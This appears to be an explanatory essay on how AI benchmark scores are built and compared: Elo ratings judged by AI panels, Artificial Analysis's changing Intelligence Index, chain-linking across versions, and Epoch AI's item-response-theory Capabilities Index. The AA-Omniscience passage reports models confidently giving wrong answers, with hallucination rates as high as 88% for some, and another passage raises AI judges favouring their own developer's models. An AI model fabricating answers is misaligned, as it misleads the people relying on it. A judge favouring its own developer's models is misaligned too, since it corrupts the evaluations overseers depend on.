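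Judges' mistakes therefore compress the scale, most of all between models that are far apart. If judges are right 90% of the time, even a model that always does better work would win only 90% of its direct matches, which is a lead of 382 points. The correction is an improvement, and Artificial Analysis reports that it largely preserved the order of the models. But it isn't a re-anchoring, because it stretches the gaps unequally. Readers who compare ratings from before and after September could mistake the stretch for progress.

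New judges can cause the same trouble. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its judges for both GDPval-AA and a similar test, AA-Briefcase, with a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A new judge that is better at telling good work from bad widens the gaps between models, and one that prefers different qualities can reorder them. A judge that is merely harsher has no such effect, since it still has to pick one of two answers. A judge might also favour work from its own developer's models, so the company spreads the comparisons evenly over the three judges to limit this. Having both the old and the new panel judge a few hundred of the same matches would show how much the ratings depend on the judges, though the company would have to pay twice for those matches.

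The choice of opponents matters whenever odds don't multiply, meaning that A's odds of beating C aren't A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. Suppose A and B each play 100 matches against an old model, and A wins 91 while B wins 76. A is ahead by about 200 rating points. Then a new model with a different style of work joins, and A and B each play 100 matches against it. A wins 24 and B wins 50. When two models have played the same schedule, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by total wins, so B overtakes A by 126 to 115 although neither has changed. No anchor can prevent this, because a single number can't express A's weakness against the new model.

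Rating systems also need a rule for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* faults Arena's type of ranking for neglecting them. If A wins 15 matches out of 100, B wins 5 and the other 80 are ties, counting each tie as half a win gives A a lead of 35 rating points, while leaving the ties out gives it a lead of 191. Ties should become more common as models improve, at least on tasks that both models can do perfectly, so counting them as half-wins will make later gains look smaller. The best chess engines would already mostly draw from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions. Harder tasks would similarly reduce ties between AI models.

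### How AA-Briefcase ratings enter an index

AA-Briefcase gives models 91 tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks and involving thousands of files. Judges compare the models' work on the quality of its analysis and presentation. They also check each piece of work against a list of requirements, and the results of these checks are converted into artificial matches between models. All three sets of results go into one Elo rating, with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning fixed at 1000.

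This rating supplies 15% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. To put it on the same footing as the index's other tests, the company computes

clamp((rating − 500) / 2000),

where "clamp" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1.

| Rating | Clamped value | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 1400 | 0.45 | 6.75 |
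| 2500 | 1 | 15 |
| 2900 | 1 | 15 |

Any gain of 400 rating points between 500 and 2500 adds 400 / 2000 = 0.2 of the 15 available index points, or 3 points. This is much better than using the win rate against GPT-5.5, which would give about 6 index points for the first 400 rating points above GPT-5.5 and only 1.2 for the next 400. But models rated 2500 and 2900 both get 15 index points, even though the second would beat the first ten times out of eleven.

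The upper limit is probably far off. A model rated 2500 would beat GPT-5.5 (medium) about 5,600 times for each loss. The lower limit is closer, since it affects any model that loses to GPT-5.5 (medium) more than about 18 times for each win. Many models from 2024 might well do that, and they would all get zero however much they differ. Artificial Analysis says it may change the limits as models improve. If it replaced 500 with 1000 in the formula, a model rated 1400 would drop from 6.75 index points to 3, and its new score could not be compared with its old one.

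Freezing is the more immediate problem. The index uses the rating a model had when the company added it, while the AA-Briefcase leaderboard can change with every new match. Freezing keeps a model's index score from drifting each time a competitor releases something, so a score quoted in a company's advertising doesn't go out of date within weeks. But the index can then mix ratings from different fits. If model X enters at 1500, later matches lower it to 1440, and model Y then enters at 1460, the leaderboard has Y ahead by 20 points. The index still counts X at 1500, so it has X ahead by 40 rating points, or 0.3 index points.

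A discrepancy of that size hardly matters, but freezing some ratings before a change of method and others after it would. In the earlier example, Crowd-BT turned a lead of 272 points into one of 400. A model frozen at 1272 before the change would get 0.96 fewer index points than an equally good one that entered afterwards at 1400. The company gave AA-Briefcase a new version number, 1.1, when it adopted Crowd-BT, so it may well have recalculated every model's rating then. It did so for GDPval-AA early in 2026, when it updated the ratings in the index after fixing a fault in the software that runs the models' code.

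### What a win rate leaves out

A judge who picks the better of two answers doesn't record how much better it was. Suppose model B's reports are identical to model A's except that B always gets one minor date right that A gets wrong. A careful judge prefers B every time, so B's lead over A grows without limit as more comparisons are made. Model C's reports would save a client millions but are badly formatted, so the judge prefers them to A's only three times out of four, which gives C a 191-point lead over A. The ratings therefore put B far above C, even though an employer would prefer C.

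This matters less in games, where the aim is to win, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* starts from that difference. If one model beats another at competitive programming 999 times out of 1,000, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it 1,000 times better at programming. The essay adds that even in chess, the best engines never lose to people, yet few would call them infinitely better. They win mainly because they never make a clear mistake, while people eventually do.

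The same difference in skill also produces different win rates in different contests. The stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football, where luck plays a larger part. Tennis ratings would therefore be more spread out than football ratings. Everyday chatbot questions seem more like football. In LMArena's sample *Arena-Rank* results for votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads at 1124 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth at 1061. At those ratings, voters would prefer the larger model only 59% of the time. On many questions, both models presumably give good answers, and the vote comes down to taste.

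Arena has found that the rating gaps between models depend on how difficult the questions are. In November 2025 it introduced a leaderboard based on the 5.5% of prompts that require the most expert knowledge and reasoning, and reported that this leaderboard separated the models more sharply. So the same two models might be 60 points apart on everyday questions and 150 points apart on expert ones. For the same reason, a 100-point gain on Arena and a 100-point gain on GDPval-AA are not equal amounts of progress, although both leaderboards report Elo ratings calculated with the same formula.

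## Why does a composite index fall while the models improve?

AA-Briefcase is one of nine tests that Artificial Analysis averages into its Intelligence Index, a single score that news reports and developers often quote to show which model is ahead. The best score on the index was 73 in December 2025. By November 2026 it was 65, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Developers released several generations of stronger models in those eleven months, but the top score fell because Artificial Analysis changed the tests. Only two of the ten tests from December 2025 remain in any form, and both are new versions, so reading the two scores as one series would wrongly suggest that AI got worse.

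### What a change of tests does to an average

The index is a weighted average:

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

where each *s* is a model's score on one test, from 0 to 100, each *w* is that test's weight, and the weights add up to 100%. In September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line with a weight of 10%, so that test supplied 5.9 of Astra's 53 index points.

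If the company swaps one test for another and keeps the weight the same, a model's index score changes by

*w* × (score on the new test − score on the old test).

If a model scores 95 on a test with a weight of 10% and 15 on its replacement, it loses 8 index points. Three such swaps lower its index score by 24 points. Roughly this happened in January 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed three tests that the leading models had largely mastered and added three harder ones. VentureBeat reported that the best model scored 11.5% on one of the new tests, the physics test CritPt.

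The new test is harder, so every model's score falls, but by different amounts. A weaker model that scored 60 on the old test and 10 on the new one loses only 5 index points. The two models were 3.5 index points apart on the old test and are 0.5 apart on the new one, so this swap hides most of the difference between them. A different swap might widen the gap. Changing the weights has similar effects even if the tests stay the same. Moving 10% of the weight from a test on which a model scores 80 to one on which it scores 30 lowers that model's index by 5 points.

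### The versions since September 2025

The next table lists every version since 3.0 that changed which tests are in the index, with the best score before and after each change. The August 2025 figure comes from a newsletter post by datamager that tries to repair the series.

| Version | Start | Tests added | Tests removed | Best score before | Best score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | none | 69 (August) | 73 (by December) |
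| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 73 | 50 |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | GDPval-AA v1, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | about 65 | 60 |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 63 (August) | 53 |
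| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset), AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, AA-Omniscience v1 | at least 53 | 58 |

The figure of 65 for early June is an estimate. On 10 June Artificial Analysis placed the newly released Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of the best model from any other company, GPT-5.5, which scored about 60.

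The company also issued smaller updates that kept the same list of tests. In version 4.1.1, on 6 August 2026, it replaced the AI models that grade three of the tests and corrected the grading of a fourth. Artificial Analysis (2026) said that most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model. Versions 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 changed the judges and how the Elo ratings are fitted, and 5.0.1 regraded CritPt v2. The current version is 5.0.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Artificial Analysis also replaced two graders during version 4.0 without issuing a new version number, so even scores with the same version label may not be strictly comparable.

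After each fall, the best score rises again as new models come out. When version 5.0 launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 59 the next day, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65 within weeks.

### The same models before and after each change

The same models scored differently before and after a change in the tests, which is the clearest evidence that the tests caused the falls. For January, the old scores come from aigazine and the new ones from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. For June, the old scores come from a 7 June leaderboard, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), and the new ones from Artificial Analysis's (2026) announcement of version 4.1. The September comparison uses scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on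 17 July, plus the August score of Claude Opus 5.

| Change | Model | Score before | Score after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | 0.68 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | 0.66 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | 0.70 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 0.91 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 0.91 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 0.80 |
| | MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 0.80 |
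| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 0.78 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 0.85 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | 0.81 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 0.80 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | 1.08 |

A change of tests can also raise scores, as the last row shows. Astra gained 4 points in October although the model was the same. One small cause is that Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents on which Astra scored only 33%. If the freed 5% of the weight had gone to tests on which Astra scored 53, its average, its index score would have risen by 1 point.

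The gaps between models changed too. Claude Opus 4.8 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4 points in early June and by 10 points later that month. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 points on version 4.3 a little later. Astra's lead of 19.2 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench adds 1.9 index points, which could by itself account for the wider gap. When version 5.0 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model had widened from 3 points to 12. That change seems mostly to reflect the choice of tests rather than a sudden setback for open models.

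### Why Artificial Analysis changes the tests

The company's first reason is that the leading models had saturated some of the tests, so it dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond in September. VentureBeat described the fall from 73 to 50 in January as a deliberate way to restore room for improvement.

Another motive for changing the index is to make it more relevant. It used to consist largely of exam questions and short programming problems, but now gives most of its weight to longer jobs that are closer to what customers pay for, such as changing real software or carrying out several weeks of simulated office work. The third motive is to stop developers from training on the questions. Tests with private questions or answers rose from 20% of the index in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5.0.

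These are good reasons if the purpose of the index is to help someone choose a model today, and a saturated index would be little use for measuring progress either. But frequent changes make it hard to compare scores over time. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, it said it had held back updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out, but that the frontier was moving too quickly to wait for version 5.

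### What the changes cost readers

Statements about the index go out of date even if they were true when made. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis counted six companies with a model above 50, but in September it counted only two, Anthropic and OpenAI. The count fell because a score of 50 had become harder to reach, not because any company's models had become worse.

The changes can also hide gains. In January the best score on CritPt was 11.5%. The index now uses only a hard subset of version 2, which leaves out the 30 problems that seven frontier models all solved. Each of those models would score at least 43% on the full set. Some of that rise may come from the revised problems and from a tool that lets models run code, but much of it probably comes from better physics reasoning.

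Older models often get no score on the new version. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, matched 87 models to pages on the Artificial Analysis site. On 2 November, six days after version 5.0 launched, only 15 of them had an overall score for that version. Artificial Analysis may have added others since, but a company has little reason to spend money running outdated models on difficult tests. Raschka therefore keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and records the date he collected them. Anyone quoting the index should give at least the version and the date.

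Readers can avoid some of the breaks by following one test that has stayed the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has been in the index since September, and by late November the best score on it had risen from 59.1% to 67.2%, or from about 39 of its 66 tasks to about 44. But a single test covers only one kind of work, and most tests have not stayed in the index long enough to show much of a trend.

### Linking the versions like a price index

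Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem when they update the basket of goods they track. They find the cost of both baskets in the same month and join the two series there, which is called chain-linking. Suppose the old basket costs £100 one December and £110 the next, when the new basket costs £200. A year later the new basket costs £210. Over the two years, prices rose by a factor of

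(110 / 100) × (210 / 200) = 1.155,

or 15.5%. The step from £110 to £200 drops out because it only reflects the change of basket.

For the Intelligence Index, a model with scores on both versions takes the place of the shared month. In the table, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the models with both scores for January's change. Their ratios of new to old score are 0.685, 0.700 and 0.658, which average 0.681. GPT-5.2 at its medium reasoning setting scored 67 on version 3.0, so multiplying by the average ratio gives a predicted score of about 46 on version 4.0. The highest and lowest ratios give 47 and 44.

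One way to measure the linking error is to predict each of the three models' scores from the average ratio of the other two. This method predicts 49.5 for GPT-5.2, which scored 50; 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 49; and 50.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 48. The predictions miss by between 0.5 and about 2.6 points. The three models are only 2 points apart on version 4.0, so the linking error is as large as the differences people want to read from the index.

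No formula can convert old scores into new ones exactly, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 73 on version 3.0 but scored 50 and 48 on the new version. The ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.5 moving from 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 1 point ahead. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that 4-point swing. Artificial Analysis puts the margin of error on an index score at less than 1 point either way, and a comparison of four such scores would have a margin of about 2 points.

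Part of the swing comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that VentureBeat reports entered the index as two components worth 6.25% each. One is accuracy, and the other is 100% minus the hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%, so it earned 5.3 index points. Google's two leading models were more accurate, at 54% and 51%, but had hallucination rates of 88% and 85%, so each earned only about 4.1. The old index barely measured whether models admit what they don't know, and its scores could not have predicted which models would benefit from the change.

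Linking errors are much larger for models further behind the leaders. In June, both leading models' scores fell to about 91% of their old values. Applying that ratio to MiMo-V2.5-Pro's old score predicts 49, but its actual score was 42. The same method overestimates Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 3.

### How much did the frontier rise in 2026?

Despite these errors, chain-linking can give a rough answer for the best models. The next chain compares leading models within a version, then links to the next version through a model scored on both.

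| Version | Earlier model | Later model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 50 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61.4 | 1.23 |
| 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 1.07 |
| 4.3 | Claude Fable 5, 50 | GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 1.06 |
| 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 1.14 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 1.59, so the linked score of the best model rose 59% between January and November 2026. The published best score rose 30%, from 50 to 65, but 65 is an 11% fall from December's 73.

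The 59% depends on which models link the versions. If Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Claude Opus 4.8 as the link between versions 4.0 and 4.1, the total rise is 80%. With MiMo-V2.5-Pro, it is 86%. Leading models make more sense as links because the question is about the frontier, but that choice is a judgment. All three chains show that the best models improved a lot, with estimates ranging from 59% to 86%.

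The linked figure also can't be read directly as a test score. A 59% rise from GPT-5.2's 73 on version 3.0 would give 116, but the maximum is 100. Adding the point gains in the table, which total 26.4, would instead give 99.4. That score is possible, but it would mean that Claude Fable 5.2 solves nearly everything in the old index. The statisticians' method avoids this problem because prices have no ceiling, whereas a model can't gain 59% on a test it has nearly mastered. The chain therefore measures improvement on successively harder sets of tests, and it can't be used to work out what the new models would have scored on the old ones.

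### The 2026 replay of archived leaderboards

The newsletter author datamager tried a more ambitious fix in mid-2026. Artificial Analysis no longer displayed its old leaderboards, so datamager recovered copies from the Internet Archive and put four eras of the index on a single scale with no maximum. The method, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of each test together with the ability of each model. When a hard new test arrives and every model scores 15%, the low scores count as evidence that the test is hard, so the models' ratings don't fall.

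The scale sets OpenAI's o1, as of its launch in December 2024, at 1200. GPT-4 Turbo scores 530, GPT-5 scores 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1900. Between August 2025 and the time of the post, the best published score fell from 69 to 61, while the best replayed score rose by more than 300 points. Datamager also found that open models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5. By the time of the post, the best open model, Kimi K3, was 54 points behind the leader.

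These are one blogger's unreviewed results, and the code wasn't public when the post came out. Datamager reports that adding new tests changed old scores "by exactly zero", but the method guarantees this by freezing each model's score once it is set. Freezing also preserves any early mistakes, and later estimates build on them.

Datamager also claims that frozen models' scores stayed within 1% when remeasured on a new set of tests, while the same version change moved the published scores by 30% on average and by up to 50%. The 30% is credible, since the three models in January's comparison lost between 30% and 34%. A percentage of a rating means little when the scale's zero is arbitrary, so the 1% error is better expressed in time. One per cent of a rating of 1900 is 19 points, and datamager estimates that the frontier rises by 302 to 519 points a year, so the error amounts to two or three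 weeks of progress. If the result holds up, the method is far better than reading the published totals, but the post does not give the number of models checked.

Datamager also used the scale to forecast when each test in the index would stop separating the top models, defined as when they are expected to score above 90%. It estimated that GPQA had already reached that point and that Terminal-Bench 2.1 would reach it around October 2026. Artificial Analysis dropped both in September. Datamager expected τ³-Banking and SciCode to last until after 2028, but Artificial Analysis had removed both by the end of October. It replaced τ³-Banking, a simulation of customer service at a financial company, to cover a broader range of business work. So even a perfect forecast of saturation wouldn't predict the next break in the series.

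Artificial Analysis seems to have accepted that one index can't both measure performance on current tasks and track progress over time. In June 2026 it described the Intelligence Index as a measure for assessing models and "tracking AI progress". In October it described the index as a measure of performance on tasks that reflect "real-world usage today", and launched a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale. The new index will still need models with scores on both old and new tests, and few models had both after version 5.0.

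## How does item response theory put old and new benchmarks on one scale?

Item response theory (IRT) builds a common scale from the questions that exam boards repeat from year to year. It gives every pupil an ability and every question a difficulty, measured in the same units, and assumes the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. On a typical question, the chance is 73% for a pupil one unit above the difficulty and 27% for a pupil one unit below it.

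Suppose last year's exam included a question with a difficulty of 0, and 73% of this year's pupils get it right. If they are all about equally able, their ability is about 1. Only 27% of them get a new question right, so its difficulty must be about 2. Next year the examiners can drop the old question and keep the new one, and the scores will still be on the original scale.

AI benchmarks are linked through the models tested on them. Different benchmarks rarely share questions, but the same model can be tested on many of them, and a fixed version of it does not learn between tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the index combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, with their relative difficulty calculated from the models that had taken more than one.

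For example, suppose model A took only an old test and scored 50%, and model C took only a new one and scored 73%. Model B took both, scoring 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. B is therefore 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 3 units harder. A is level with the old test and C is 1 unit above the new one, so C is 4 units above A, although they never took the same test.

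This comparison depends entirely on B's scores. If B had scored 12% on the new test, perhaps because of a badly worded prompt, the new test would appear 4 units harder than the old one and C would be 5 units above A. If several models take both tests, such errors partly average out.

### The formula

Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark the way a school examiner treats a single question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

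expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into a percentage. Each AI model has one capability, which becomes its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which IRT also calls discrimination. The slope determines how sharply the expected score rises as capability increases.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. The first three rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the other two follow from the formula.

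| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) very well, but it is almost useless for comparing a model at 160 with one at 170. WeirdML is less sensitive in the middle of its range, but a model at 170 would still be 12 percentage points short of a perfect score. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the best models would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

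The slope mostly reflects how much a benchmark's problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all within a short stretch of progress.

### The "Rosetta Stone" fit

The method behind the ECI comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible scores. They left out any model with three or fewer scores. When they relaxed that rule, the overall results were similar, but more models got implausibly high or low capability estimates.

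The researchers then looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the sum of squared errors between the predicted and real scores. They added a small penalty for large values, known as regularisation. Without some such penalty, a model with perfect scores on every test it took would be given an infinite capability.

As with Elo ratings, the results alone don't determine the scale. The predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by 5, or if they all double while every slope halves. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Using a different benchmark as the reference changed the estimates very little.

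They also compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which a score rises in a straight line with capability and stays flat once it reaches 0% or 100%. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%, and both typically missed by about 10 percentage points. Two other standard criteria slightly favoured the S-curve.

However, the two rules give different results for gaps near the ends of a test. Going from 10% to 20% takes as much extra capability as going from 45% to 55% under the straight line, but twice as much under the S-curve. Whether ECI points are equal units of ability therefore depends partly on which rule is used, and these data can't determine which one to use.

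Other checks were more reassuring. The researchers estimated that the frontier had risen by 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also tested whether developers had tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers had reported results for than on others. That difference equals only two or three months of progress and could easily arise by chance.

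The fit is weakest on the newest and hardest tests. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.5 and scores 5% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is 4.0 if its slope is 2, but 5.4 if its slope is 1. Until some model does well on it, there is little evidence for choosing between these estimates. The researchers think their difficulty estimates for such tests are probably too high.

### From the raw scale to 130 and 150

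Epoch AI instead fixes the current ECI's raw scale by requiring the benchmarks' difficulties to add up to zero and their slopes to multiply to one. This sets the zero and the unit for a single fit, but both can change when a benchmark is added. For example, if three benchmarks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a fourth is added with a difficulty of 4, the average becomes 1, so every difficulty and capability has to drop by 1 to bring the sum of the difficulties back to zero.

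A last step converts the raw values into published scores:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*₁) / (*C*₂ − *C*₁),

where *C* is the model's raw capability, *C*₁ is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and *C*₂ is GPT-5's. If those two have raw capabilities of 1.0 and 2.0, a new model at 2.5 gets an ECI of 160. If a hard benchmark then pushes all three down by 1, to 0, 1.0 and 1.5, the new model still gets 160.

Applying the same formula to the capabilities in "Rosetta Stone" gives values close to those in the ECI table of 1 September 2026, although Epoch AI had added many models and results by then.

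| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

None of the converted values is more than 1.5 points out. (The paper's figures for o1 and GPT-5 are for their high reasoning settings.)

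### What happens when an anchor moves

Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new results for some can change the estimates for others. Suppose new data raise GPT-5's raw capability from 2.0 to 2.1 and leave everything else alone. GPT-5 still gets 150, because the formula fixes it there. The new model, still at 2.5, now gets

130 + 20 × 1.5 / 1.1 = 157.3.

GPT-5 sets the size of a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a higher estimate of its capability can change other models' scores even when those models haven't changed. If the new estimate shrinks every other model's distance from 130 by a factor of 1.1, a model that scored 160 loses 2.7 points, and an old model with a raw capability of 0 rises from 110 to 111.8. A frontier rising at 14 points a year would seem to rise at 12.7.

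This doesn't matter within a single table, because only the unit has changed. It becomes a problem when someone compares a score from one table with a score from a later one.

An earlier Epoch AI table is based on 1,123 results for 147 models, the newest from September 2025. The next table compares some of the earlier table's scores with those in the September 2026 table. It leaves out models that the earlier table lists at several reasoning settings, because the September 2026 table gives one score per model.

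| Model | Earlier ECI | ECI, September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 134.87 | 140.58 | +5.71 |
| Qwen3-Max | 140.77 | 143.82 | +3.05 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.49 | 137.63 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 145.90 | 146.91 | +1.01 |
| Grok 3 | 138.07 | 139.07 | +1.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.74 | 126.51 | −0.23 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.83 | 113.57 | −3.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.94 | 93.91 | −6.03 |

Many of the models between the two anchors gained about a point, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Medium 3. A likely cause of these similar gains is that the anchors' raw estimates fell slightly relative to the rest. The published scores aren't enough to separate this effect from that of new results. The GPT-5 anchor may also have changed slightly, because the earlier table used the model's medium reasoning setting and put the high setting at 149.63.

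Kimi K2 went from 1.6 points below GPT-4.5 to 3.0 points above it. A change of anchor can't cause this, because the conversion formula never changes the order of two models, so Epoch AI must have revised its raw capability estimate for Kimi K2, GPT-4.5, or both. The revision equals about five months of frontier progress, and Kimi K2's old score lies outside the margin of error around its new one.

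The scores of the oldest and weakest models also changed a lot. These scores depend on a handful of early benchmarks, and they are far from both anchors, so a small change in the scale's unit has a large effect on them.

Revisions of a point or so are too small to hide a year's progress, but they can easily exceed the gap between two rival models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that scores may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed, and that Epoch AI may revisit the two anchors as new models and benchmarks arrive. Changing the anchors would require converting the older scores as well.

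### The Bayesian method

The regularised fit produced a single best value for each capability. To estimate the margins of error, Epoch AI drew random samples from its data, refitted the index to each and measured how much the scores varied. It has since replaced this approach with a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry described the change in a report of 4 November 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page.

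The new method assumes very little in advance about capability and difficulty, allowing any raw value from −50 to 50. It uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power, so nothing in it forces newer models to look better.

Epoch AI's item response theory model also allows for noise in the scores, with a separate amount for each benchmark. If a benchmark's results typically stray 10 points from an expected score of 50%, the model assumes they stray 6 points from an expected 90% and 2 points from an expected 99%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% would break the calculation, so Epoch AI enters them as 0.1% and 99.9%.

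A computer then draws thousands of sets of values that fit the scores reasonably well. Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, using that draw's own values for the two anchors. A model's published ECI is its average over the draws, and the margin of error runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Here is how three draws might look for two imaginary models, X and Y:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
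|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raw | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, raw | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| X, raw | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Y, raw | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.35 |
| X, ECI | 160 | 158.3 | 162.5 |
| Y, ECI | 158 | 156.7 | 161.3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 in every draw, so neither has a margin of error. Their raw capabilities are as uncertain as X's, but the conversion shifts that uncertainty to the other models' scores. An ECI margin therefore measures how well Epoch AI knows a model's position relative to the anchors, not how well it knows the anchors' raw capabilities.

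Overlapping margins can also make two models look harder to separate than they are. The ranges for X (158.3 to 162.5) and Y (156.7 to 161.3) overlap heavily, but X is ahead in all three draws. Much of the variation comes from the anchors, which move X and Y together. The Bayesian method makes it possible to count the draws in which one model beats another, which is a better comparison than checking whether their ranges overlap.

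### Which results count

The formula can only produce scores between 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI leaves out Elo ratings, such as those from the web-design leaderboard WebDev Arena. The same rule would exclude other ratings based on comparing models with each other. This is a loss, because these ratings cover things that are hard to mark right or wrong, such as the quality of a report. Epoch AI could convert them to win rates against a fixed opponent, but win rates also have a ceiling.

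Epoch AI used to require at least four benchmark results before it would score a model. It now requires at least four results between 10% and 90% after normalisation. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.3, so one lucky answer near the top can move the estimate as far as many answers in the middle. Epoch still uses all the scores of a model that meets the requirement, including the extreme ones.

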